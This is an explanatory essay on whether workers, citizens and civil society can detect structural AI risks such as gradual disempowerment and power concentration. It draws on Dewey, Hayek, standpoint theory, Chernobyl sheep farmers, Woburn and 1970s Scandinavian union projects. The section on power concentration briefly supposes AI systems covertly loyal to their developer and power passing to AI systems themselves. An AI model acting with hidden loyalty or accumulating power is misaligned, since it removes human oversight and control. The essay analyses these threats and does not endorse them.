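# Can workers, citizens and civil society identify structural AI risks such as power concentration and disempowerment?

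## What structural AI risks are and who might identify them

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) arise from how the technology changes incentives, institutions and power relations. Harm can follow even when each AI system works as intended and nobody misuses it. Job displacement is the most familiar example. Others are weaker bargaining power for workers, routine surveillance, and institutional capture, in which a regulator or another public body comes to serve the interests it should check. Such changes are usually slow, and some researchers argue that they could eventually leave humanity without control of its own affairs.

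Much AI safety work tests systems for faults and dangerous abilities, but these tests reveal little about risks that come from how a working system changes the things around it. Workers, citizens and civil society organisations live with these changes, so some argue that they are comparatively well placed to spot such risks. The comparison is with their ability to spot other AI risks. A warehouse worker doesn't have to understand labour markets better than an economist, as long as she is more useful here than she would be in checking whether a model can help design a pathogen. How far the claim holds depends a good deal on the structural risk in question.

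### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to correct analysts' habit of dividing the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, such as forging a video to disrupt an election. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Dividing risks this way focuses attention on the last step in a causal chain, and so on remedies such as ethics guidelines, punishment and better engineering.

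Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look beyond the immediate cause of a harm to the conditions that made it likely. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off. Their example was the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war, even though the trains ran as intended. As a rough test, they proposed asking whether a change in one person's behaviour, such as a less malicious user or a more careful engineer, would considerably reduce the risk. It would in cases of misuse or accident, but a structural risk would stay much the same.

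In a hypothetical case, a translation agency starts to use AI for first drafts and pays its freelancers half the old rate to correct them. It can now charge less, and rival agencies lose customers until they do the same. After a few years, freelancers across the city earn less, and no agency pays the old rate. The software translates well, and no manager has broken a rule or wished anyone harm. A manager who refused to cut rates would probably have lost business, and rates would have fallen anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe named labour displacement, monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy as effects of this type.

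When people call a harm "structural", part of what they usually mean is that nobody in particular is to blame. In a comment on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. This affects who finds out about such harms, because lawsuits, formal complaints and incident reports usually start from a fault that somebody can identify, and the freelancers in the example would struggle to name one.

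Existing structures also influence AI. Commercial pressure, for example, was largely responsible for an accident in early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

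Because of such overlaps, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structure as a perspective that can be taken on any risk. On their account, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, but not what share of AI risk is structural. They accept that some risks involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as surveillance that spreads because AI makes it profitable. Anyone who argues that participation is suited to "structural risk" should therefore say which risk they mean. The argument is most interesting for risks like the surveillance example, which arise almost entirely from incentives.

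Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, turned the perspective into a classification with three parts:

- *Antecedent structural causes* exist before the AI system does its damage. A company that releases an unsafe model early because a competitor is close behind is an example.
- *Antecedent AI system causes* start with the technology. Kilian's main example is the recommendation algorithm on social media, which he and many others hold partly responsible for political polarisation.
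- *Deleterious feedback loops* occur when the two feed each other. Companies race for market share, governments invest in AI for reasons of national security, the investment speeds up the race, and governments come to depend on a handful of suppliers. Kilian calls this dependence a subtle form of state capture.

He concedes that the scheme has a chicken-and-egg problem, since every interaction sets off others. He identifies trust, power and incentives as the forces driving all three categories, and traces them from the individual to the global level. The loops are the most useful addition here because they explain how a series of minor, separately defensible decisions could produce a large change.

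These writers mostly looked to specialists to detect structural risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for social scientists and historians to join the engineers, because such scholars study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them. They did not mention workers or the public as a source of evidence. Kilian proposed scenario mapping, simulation and foresight exercises.

### Gradual disempowerment

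*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how structural change could end in catastrophe. It describes a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Critics doubt several steps of the argument, but it has become a common reference point.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states, for all their failures, currently produce outcomes that people broadly want, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which protects people's interests even when nobody is steering. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence more important, and harder to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

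The economy depends on people to produce most things and to buy them with their wages. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in seeing this as a main reason why states became more responsive to their citizens. They point to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and have less need to be responsive. Culture depends on people too, since ideas and customs need people to hold and practise them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has roughly limited the damage it can do.

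AI could remove institutions' dependence on people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. A technology that can do nearly all cognitive work would leave them far fewer jobs to move into. Firms that insisted on human staff or close human oversight would be at a disadvantage to firms that did not. Human workers take years to train, and employers pay social contributions on their wages, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Firms and individuals add to the pressure when they stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon have. As wages shrink, people have less influence as consumers, and strikes lose force when employers have an alternative to human workers. A government that taxes AI profits has less reason to support its citizens' productivity, and an automated police force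 or army contains nobody who might refuse an order. In culture, AI systems may come to write, select and circulate much of what people read and watch, and provide some of their company.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems would correct one another, because each can influence the others for harm as readily as for good. The tobacco industry used its economic power for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people would have similar motives to influence the rules on replacement. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and distributes the money, citizens keep an income but depend on a state that no longer relies on them. The same incentives also affect all three systems at once. All of this could happen without a plot by AI systems or anyone else, if managers, officials and consumers simply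 follow their incentives.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. *Relative disempowerment* means that people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, but their share of influence over what happens declines, even as GDP rises, crime falls, public services improve and elections take place on schedule. For culture, they compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and inter-tribal ties have in some ways grown stronger with modern technology while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. *Absolute disempowerment* means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In politics, it means that the state comes to treat human input as a source of error or a security risk.

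The two conditions would leave different evidence. People who cannot afford food know it, whether or not they know the cause. Relative disempowerment is harder to detect, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that growth could mask it. They therefore want indicators of human influence: labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate figure, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can still understand it. They admit that measurement is difficult because there is often no outside reference point for how well a society serves its members. Most of these indicators are figures for a whole economy or society, of the kind that statisticians compile, and none is testimony from affected people.

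### Accumulative risk and deliberate power concentration

Gradual disempowerment is easy to confuse with accumulative risk, a related idea that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts it with the usual picture of a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligent machine, which she calls the decisive hypothesis. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

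Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Several of these are examples of misuse, so accumulative risk is broader than structural risk. Her scenario also ends in a collapse set off by a trigger, whereas gradual disempowerment need not involve any breakdown. Institutions might run more smoothly than before, with people no longer in charge of them.

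Discussions of AI have tended to separate existential risks, which threaten extinction or an unrecoverable decline, from "social" risks such as discrimination, surveillance and job loss. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to warn about AI, said in 2023 that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis links the two kinds of risk. The harms that people already report are real whether or not she is right, but if she is, some of them are early steps toward catastrophe.

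The other related risk is deliberate power concentration, in which a few people use AI to gather economic, political or coercive power. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile first published in April 2025 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes. In a power grab, someone uses AI to take over existing institutions, for example through military systems trained to be loyal to one official or secretly loyal to their developer. Economic forces could make some actors so rich that they can bypass governments. "Epistemic interference" erodes most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate. The routes can support each other, since wealth buys influence over information and institutions are easier to take over when the public is confused.

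Only the power grab requires someone who intends it. The economic route overlaps heavily with gradual disempowerment, although Kulveit and colleagues also worry that power may pass to the AI systems themselves, even from the rich and powerful. Specialists disagree about which danger is greater. In the forum post *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reports that some people mainly fear a deliberate seizure of power by a company head or a head of state, while others mainly fear incentives that empower the few without anyone aiming for it. She presents the profile as an interim overview and wishes the relative importance of these dynamics were better understood. Which danger is greater affects who could give a warning, because a drift in wages and bargaining power affects millions of people, whereas perhaps only a few engineers could discover a secret loyalty in a military system.

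### Identifying a risk, and the forms participation takes

Risk identification, the first step of risk management, produces a list of what could go wrong before anyone estimates how likely or severe each item is. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) follows the same order: organisations need to identify risks reliably, assess them accurately and respond to them adequately, and this applies to structural risks as well as to accidents and misuse. If nobody lists a risk, it will not be assessed or addressed, however good the later steps are.

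Experts usually draw up the lists of AI risks. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which participants typically answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier results. It reports severity ratings for risks including "power centralization", which it describes as an AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those with access to or ownership of powerful systems. Affected people might add specific cases of this general risk, identifying the workplace or agency involved, when the concentration began and how it happened.

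Participatory identification means that affected people or their organisations supply, collect or interpret the evidence. Affected people are workers, residents, users and others who live with a system's effects but do not control it. The idea predates the current interest in AI. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023) traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions tried to work with researchers to shape working conditions in factories. Participatory action research, in which affected communities lead in defining a problem, developed even earlier.

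For structural risks the main forms are the following.

- *Surveys* can show how common an experience is. The respondents supply the evidence, but researchers choose the questions, so a survey may miss a risk that nobody thought to ask about.
- *Trade unions* hear grievances from many workplaces and can compare them. *Works councils*, the elected employee bodies that exist by law in Germany and several other European countries, have rights to information and consultation, and can learn of a monitoring system before the employer switches it on.
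- *Worker-run data collection* relies on pooled records. Couriers or drivers combine their pay slips and app logs to find a pattern that no single person could see, and they keep control of the interpretation.
- *Civil society investigations* are the work of journalists, campaign groups and residents, who request documents, interview people and examine public records. Data & Society cites the Invisible Institute, whose community-driven labelling of data turned poorly structured records of police violence into a resource for holding the institution to account. Kilian warns that journalists and watchdogs often lack the access or the technical expertise to examine proprietary systems, particularly in defence.
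- *Employees who speak out* can describe plans and practices that outsiders have no means of seeing. Those who work for an AI developer fit the definition of affected people only loosely, since they help to build the system, but few of them control what their employer does with it.

Participation also varies in how much it lets people decide. Data & Society notes that when technology companies consult people, they mostly ask whether a product is easy to use and seldom whether it fits those people's values. The people most affected by a system are often not its users, as with police technology. Data & Society also cites researchers who warn of "participation-washing", in which a consultation makes conditions look better without changing them. Such a consultation would be a poor way to find structural risks, because the organiser has already decided which topics are open for discussion.

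There are four competing views of what participation can contribute. The most hopeful is that affected people see structural risks first, because they experience a pay cut or a new monitoring tool before it shows up in any statistics. Data & Society calls such people "experiential experts". An opposing view is that people have trouble noticing their own gradual losses, so those closest to the change may be among the last to recognise it.

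Others accept that people notice harm in their own lives but hold that predicting catastrophic outcomes requires other methods, such as modelling and forecasting. A passage in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) supports this view by arguing that concentration of power alone does not establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. The remaining view is that participation matters more for the power it gives people than for the knowledge it produces. For example, a union that can refuse a surveillance system changes who decides whether it is used, even if the union discovers nothing that experts had missed.

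## The case for relying on workers, citizens and civil society

People who expect workers and citizens to notice structural risks usually rely on one of three arguments: workers and citizens are positioned to see changes that others may miss, the relevant information is scattered among them, or others have reasons not to look. These arguments come from very different traditions. The second draws on Friedrich Hayek, a lifelong critic of trade union power.

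### The wearer of the shoe

The best-known argument that people affected by a problem are well placed to notice it is in John Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey, an American philosopher, was answering critics who thought ordinary voters too ignorant to govern and wanted experts to do it instead. He replied that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. He argued that experts who form a separate class lose touch with the needs they should serve, and that voting and debate help by bringing people's troubles into the open. He conceded, though, that people often have a confused idea of what those troubles are.

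Dewey expected experts to establish the facts and the public to judge what those facts meant for its common concerns. The freelance translators in the earlier example can report that their pay has halved, but they may need investigators to find out that every other agency in the city has made the same cut, and why.

Feminist philosophers developed standpoint theory from the 1970s onward, partly out of Marxist ideas about the working class. It holds that social position shapes what a person can readily know, and that disadvantaged people can learn things the advantaged have no need to notice. *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) attacked the ideal of an observer who sees everything from nowhere. It argued that every observer has a body and a place in society, so objectivity "turns out to be about particular and specific embodiment". *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) defended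 "strong objectivity", the view that researchers should start from the lives of people at the bottom of a hierarchy and examine their own assumptions as closely as they examine anything else.

Suppose a call centre buys software that scores its clerks. An engineer would probably ask whether the scores are accurate. Someone thinking about a clerk's working day might ask questions about power, such as who can see the scores, what they can do with them, and whether the clerk can still refuse an unreasonable request. These questions would remain even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

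On most versions of standpoint theory, a group achieves a standpoint by comparing experiences and arguing about their causes. A union branch that has argued about a new system for six months might therefore have one, while a survey of isolated individuals would fall short. Critics and admirers both tend to overstate the theory, which doesn't hold that hardship automatically brings insight or that all workers see things the same way. Haraway warned against romanticising the view from below, and Harding thought that the lives of marginalised people give researchers questions more than answers.

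*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) makes a similar argument about people who build AI. It proposes workshops where they would ask, for example, how their design choices "participate in geopolitics and global power dynamics". The paper treats awareness of structural effects as something to cultivate, and accepts that indirect harms are hard to observe. This fits standpoint theory well, but it differs from the idea that affected people simply see these risks.

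### Scattered information

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues against central economic planning. A planner would need to know the circumstances of every firm and household, but no one person has all that knowledge. It is scattered among the people on the spot, in pieces that are often incomplete or contradictory. Hayek had in mind everyday facts, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. He thought that practically everyone knows something of this kind that nobody else does.

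Hayek also argued that statistics cannot capture such knowledge, because statisticians have to ignore differences of time and place to add things up. His argument applies to the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues recommend for tracking disempowerment. Labour's share of GDP, for example, may stay level while clerks in one industry lose all say over their hours. The clerks know this, and some may also know that their jobs are about to go.

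Hayek's solution for combining dispersed knowledge was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know what happened. Prices are less helpful for identifying structural risk, where the cause matters a great deal. Translators' rates could fall because better software has made the work easier or because one dominant agency can now dictate terms, and the price would be the same in both cases. People who use Hayek's premise to defend participation therefore need another way to combine what people know, such as a union or pooled records. Their argument is also subject to his condition that local knowledge is useful only if the people who hold it make the decisions or actively cooperate in them, so an employer who collects suggestions and then ignores them would gain little.

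### Reasons not to look

People who gain from a change have reason not to look for its harms. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith advised readers to treat any law proposed by merchants and manufacturers with great suspicion, because their interest is never quite the same as the public's. However, he did not think workers were well placed to judge either. In his view, their interests matched those of society, but they had neither the time nor the education to understand the connection.

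*Unmitigated?* (2026) gives the argument some modern support. It compared what the world's largest companies had published with a list of AI risks, and found no company in the sample that acknowledged the risk of power centralisation and unfairly distributed benefits. Companies did acknowledge job losses. JPMorgan Chase, for example, wrote in its annual report for 2024 that technologies such as AI "may lead to workforce displacement", and IBM lists job displacement among the risks of AI agents.

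The companies may have noticed the concentration of power and still left it out of their annual reports. Those reports are for warning investors about what could hurt the company, and gaining a larger share of the world's resources seldom would. But the argument doesn't depend on anyone hiding anything, because a risk can go unlisted when the people who write the list have no reason to think about it.

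Incentives also matter where nobody stands to make money. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) examined the safety case for physics experiments that some people feared could cause a global disaster. It objected that the acceptable level of risk depended on the personal criteria of scientists "whom those in charge of experimental facilities choose to consult". Those scientists might be sincere but still unrepresentative of the public and of risk specialists.

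These arguments support relying on outsiders in general. An academic economist or a competition regulator has no stake in an AI company either, and may have more time and better data than a delivery driver. But the driver is harmed directly, so he has a reason to keep looking into the problem after others have lost interest. He also has a reason to exaggerate, and to blame AI for a pay cut that had some other cause. Workers who fear for their jobs may have an equally good reason to keep quiet.

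### Seeing a risk, seeing it first, and being relatively good at it

Advocates often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that affected people can identify structural risks at all, which a few well-documented cases would establish. A stronger claim is that they identify these risks before experts do, which requires evidence of when each group identified them. The third is that they have a comparative advantage in identifying structural risks, which requires evidence of how well the same people identify other kinds of risk.

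The bolder claim, that these groups can identify risks experts miss, is doubtful for structural risks in general. Zwetsloot and Dafoe named labour displacement and monopolistic markets in 2019, and the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had power centralisation on their list. The claim is more plausible for particular instances of these risks. A specialist may know that AI can weaken workers' bargaining power without knowing that it has done so at a given depot.

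Comparative advantage, an idea usually credited to the economist David Ricardo, was used by him in 1817 to explain why a country might import goods that it could make more cheaply itself. The same idea applies to finding AI risks. Suppose that in a month a team of experts can find either 8 cyber risks or 4 structural ones, and a panel of workers either 1 cyber risk or 3 structural ones. The experts are better at both tasks, but they give up two cyber risks for each structural risk they find, while the workers give up only a third of one.

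| How the month is spent | Cyber risks found | Structural risks found |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups split their time evenly | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Workers do only structural work; experts give it one eighth of their time | 7 + 0 = 7 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |

The second arrangement finds as many structural risks and 2.5 more cyber risks, without anyone working longer hours. This is the best argument for participation that does not depend on workers being wiser than experts. It does require that experts have other, similarly valuable uses for their time.

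The totals add one group's discoveries to the other's, so they assume that the groups find different risks. Any overlap would shrink the totals under either arrangement. The gain is most vulnerable if workers mostly report risks that experts already know about. If only one in three of the panel's structural findings is new, an even split yields 2.5 new structural risks, 2 from the experts and 0.5 from the workers, while specialisation yields 1.5. Specialisation then finds more cyber risks but one fewer structural risk. Whether that exchange is worth it depends on how serious the missed risks are, which a simple count does not measure. The count also leaves out false alarms, which somebody has to spend time checking.

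A comparative advantage also doesn't mean that workers are good at the task. A panel that could find 1 cyber risk or 3 structural ones in ten years would have the same comparative advantage as a panel that could do so in a month, but it would be nearly useless. Anyone who wants to rely on such a panel needs to know its absolute rate of success, which only the track record can show.

### Sheep farmers and leukaemia families

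Discussions of lay knowledge often cite two environmental cases. The first, studied by the sociologist Brian Wynne, began in May 1986, when rain brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl down on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. That June the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep, expecting to lift the restrictions after about three weeks. Scientists assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as clay soils do, but in the acid, peaty soils of the hills it stayed mobile and the grass kept taking it up. The last restrictions in Britain ended in 2012.

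Scientists discovered the contamination with instruments, and farmers could not have seen it. But the farmers corrected them on other points. When researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a clay mineral would reduce the uptake, farmers warned that hill sheep used to open ground would not thrive in pens, which would spoil the results. The researchers later abandoned the experiment for much the same reasons. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which the farmers knew would soon run out. In Wynne's account, the experts' main failing was to assume their general knowledge applied everywhere, without asking the people who knew the place.

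Residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, identified a cluster of childhood leukaemia themselves. Anne Anderson, whose son fell ill with leukaemia in 1972, kept meeting other local families with the same diagnosis and began to suspect the water, which tasted and smelled bad. Officials refused her request to test it. In 1979, after dumped barrels of industrial waste were found near two town wells, the state tested the wells, found solvents and closed them. Meanwhile, Anderson and her minister, Bruce Young, collected cases and mapped them with a doctor's help. In 1981 state investigators confirmed that the town had 12 cases of childhood leukaemia, where they would have expected about 5, but they could not link them to the water. Residents then worked with Harvard statisticians on a study for which volunteers telephoned thousands of households. The study linked the wells to leukaemia, but critics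 objected to its methods and to the use of volunteers with a stake in the answer.

The sociologist Phil Brown (1987) called this "popular epidemiology", meaning that lay people gather the evidence and also recruit and direct experts. Woburn fits Dewey's division of labour well, except that the people affected hired the experts themselves. It was also unusual. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman et al., 2012) reviewed 428 investigations by public health agencies over two decades. Investigators confirmed a raised rate for about 13% of the cancers in question, and only one investigation established a clear cause. Most of the communities had understandable reasons to worry, but Woburn is famous partly because its residents turned out to have a strong case.

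A shift in power is harder to detect than contamination or disease. A laboratory can measure caesium or solvents whatever the parties to a dispute believe, and doctors diagnose leukaemia by agreed criteria, so Anderson could count cases. Bargaining power can't be measured this way, and people who have lost some may lack a word for what has happened. Two drivers who get the same scheduling app might disagree about whether they are worse off, because one likes the hours and the other misses being able to argue with a dispatcher. If every employer in an industry adopts the same tools at once, there is also seldom an unaffected group for comparison.

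A shift in power can also make itself harder to detect, because those who gain power may acquire more control over records, the jobs of potential witnesses and the bodies that would investigate. A polluting company may also obstruct an investigation, as the people of Woburn knew well, but the solvent remains in the well. The two cases therefore support the claim that lay people can correct experts about local conditions, but they are much weaker evidence that lay people can recognise a structural risk.

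### Examining a system before it arrives

The union projects of 1970s Scandinavia are a closer precedent, because workers there set out to study control over work. The first began in Norway in 1971, when the Iron and Metal Workers' Union joined with researchers at the Norwegian Computing Center, including the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. Employers were introducing computer systems to plan and monitor production, and the union wanted to know how these would affect its members' jobs and the influence of its local branches.

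The researchers first expected to write reports for the union, but soon decided that the useful results would be whatever the union and its branches did to strengthen their influence. Members at several plants formed study groups, worked through teaching material on computing, and looked at how existing and planned systems would affect their workshops. They mostly asked who would hold information about production, and who would decide the order and pace of work once a computer had done the planning.

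Norwegian unions then won rights on these questions. In 1975 the national union federation and the employers' federation signed an agreement on computer-based systems. It required managers to tell employees' representatives about planned systems in language a non-specialist could understand, and early enough for their views to influence the decision. Employees could also elect a representative responsible for these systems, known as a data shop steward. Related projects followed in Sweden and Denmark.

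Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, write that this work grew out of a fear that computers would replace skilled workers or strip their jobs of skill. They credit the researchers with distinguishing two views of technology. In the "system perspective", technology is a structure that shapes and limits what people do. In the "tool perspective", it is a resource under a skilled worker's control. The same program can be either, depending on who sets the rules for its use, so workers who ask which kind they are getting are asking a question about power.

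These projects are the best historical support for the claim that workers can identify a structural effect in advance. This was possible because the unions were strong, the researchers were on their side, the system belonged to one identifiable employer, and the workers already knew how their workshop ran without it. They did not have to forecast effects on the whole economy. The projects give little idea of how often the study groups were right, because nobody counted the warnings that came true.

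Workers today would have a harder job. Elmqvist and colleagues apply their proposals mainly to systems that firms build on top of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few companies train. They argue that no community-based process could realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale to take part in that training. They also cite research by Fernando Delgado and others, who found that most participatory AI work begins after developers have made the main design decisions. A works council can still ask how a scheduling system will affect the shift supervisor's authority, but it is poorly placed to see how much its employer, and every other employer, depends on the same supplier.

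### Who makes the argument today

Labour organisations usually argue that workers have a right to be consulted. In 2017 UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, published principles for ethical AI that call for consulting workers on how firms develop and introduce AI systems. Britain's Trades Union Congress asked in 2021 for a legal duty to consult unions about high-risk AI at work. Both measures would give workers a chance to spot problems early, but workers could have a right to be consulted about their own jobs even if they never found any.

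Participatory AI researchers put more weight on what people know. Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025) write in *Participatory AI* that workers, consumer associations and civil society organisations are "often at the frontline of AI harms". In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) wants developers to begin with the people a system is most likely to harm, and she includes labour displacement among these harms. She accepts that these people do not represent everyone, but expects them to suggest specific changes that protect others too. She contrasts this approach with citizens' assemblies, whose randomly chosen members tend to reason abstractly and, by her account, may dilute the concerns of those with most at stake. The choice between the two is less obvious for structural risks, because the affected group may be the entire workforce and a random sample might notice a pattern that runs across occupations.

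Official guidance has adopted a mild version of the same idea. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a review of guidance on responsible AI, counted 22 organisations that recommend involving stakeholders because more varied perspectives help to predict risks, and 26 that recommend it because it gives affected communities a greater say. A Stanford Ethics in Society account of an AI safety workshop says that community advocacy groups "may bring significant knowledge to the table", but leaves open what role they should play.

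Some civil society organisations have already published findings on these risks. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group in New York, argued in April 2023 that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies, and returned to the point in *Artificial Power*. The 2023 argument predates much of the literature on gradual disempowerment. But the institute's staff analyse the industry professionally, so this is better evidence for the value of independent research than for the insight of people who live with AI systems.

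In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) extended the argument to the study of human extinction. They criticised an influential approach that treats failure to reach an advanced technological future as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. They argued that this approach focuses on a short list of hazards, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and neglects the political and economic forces that produce them. They also thought the field was unrepresentative of humanity in income, class, nationality and many other respects.

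Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* gives three reasons for giving more people a say in how existential risk is handled. First, the future is a shared project, so anyone who excludes people from choosing it needs a compelling reason. Second, varied groups make better judgements. Third, ordinary citizens would restrain extreme measures, because they would have to live with the results. The second reason relies on a result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group made up of the best individual problem-solvers. Hong and Page's model assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it. That is reasonable for an engineering puzzle, but people who disagree about whether they have lost power have no shared way to recognise a better answer.

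Cremer and Kemp's argument is also broader than the one about comparative advantage. They would democratise the study of every catastrophic risk, including pandemics and nuclear war, and they do not single out workers or structural change. A sceptic could reject that programme and still think workers should help watch for shifts in power, for the reasons in the worked example.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, took a related view in a 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?". According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI's risks within the social systems that surround it. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes their warning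 that unchecked digital technologies serve "power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy". Their argument concerns which risks count as safety problems, so it supports considering evidence from affected people but doesn't establish how good that evidence is. Nelson later made more concrete proposals at a Harvard event that Yoder reported on, calling for independent auditing and stronger privacy protections for workers under automated management.

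Albergotti also collected objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, told him that extinction and unfair bank loans are different risks and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, also asked people to be more precise about their concerns. This is a good objection to treating every complaint about AI as a safety warning. But concentrated power does not fit neatly into either of Yudkowsky's categories. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers losing their say over shifts and humanity losing its say over the future could have the same causes, and a worker might be the first to report the loss at work without having any opinion about humanity's future.

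## The case that slow losses hide from the people who suffer them

A worker can only report a loss of influence if she notices it. The freelance translators in the earlier example would see on their next invoice that their rates had halved. But a loss may take ten years, come with a pay rise, or change what people expect from their jobs. Several writers have argued that people often fail to see such losses. Most wrote about poverty, fishing or local politics, long before modern AI.

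### Losses that come with a pay rise

People could fail to notice relative disempowerment because they would still be growing richer. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simple model in which AI takes over every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A common explanation is that cheap machine work makes people more valuable in the remaining tasks, until too few of those tasks are left to employ everyone.

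Workers could lose economic share without seeing it in their pay. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them to workers. Some years later it produces 300 and pays workers 90. If the number of workers hasn't changed, average pay has risen by half, while labour's share has fallen from 60% to 30%. A worker would see only the rise on their pay slips, and so would a union that pooled its members' slips. Seeing the fall requires national accounts, which gives a statistician the advantage over the worker here.

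This argument applies only to people compensated for what they lose, and average pay can rise while translators' pay falls. It also concerns only money, and during the same years a clerk might notice that her manager has stopped asking for her opinion, or no longer has the authority to act on it.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", but mostly because companies that profit from replacing people have political influence, which makes it hard to stop. The public could therefore understand the problem and still be unable to prevent it.

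### Wants and memories that adjust

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to explain what he called adaptive preference formation. People stop wanting what they cannot have, without choosing to or noticing. Elster distinguished this from deliberately deciding to want less, as a Stoic might. A clerk who can no longer argue about her shifts may come to feel that she never cared much about arguing. If a survey then asked whether the new system had taken away anything she valued, she could honestly say no.

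The economist Amartya Sen, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), cited a 1944 health survey from near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen thought the widows had come to expect very little. They may also have seen no point in complaining to a surveyor, and the figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

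Complaints can also rise when conditions improve. Elster considered the possibility that the Industrial Revolution left English workers more frustrated because their wants grew faster than their means. So neither contentment nor discontent reliably measures how much influence people have. Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture raises a related difficulty because it shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, but they still think it is possible to study whether a cultural pattern is good for people.

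What people remember as normal also changes. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baselines", arguing that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures decline from there. The next generation starts from the depleted level, so a huge loss can build up over a century while each generation sees only a modest one.

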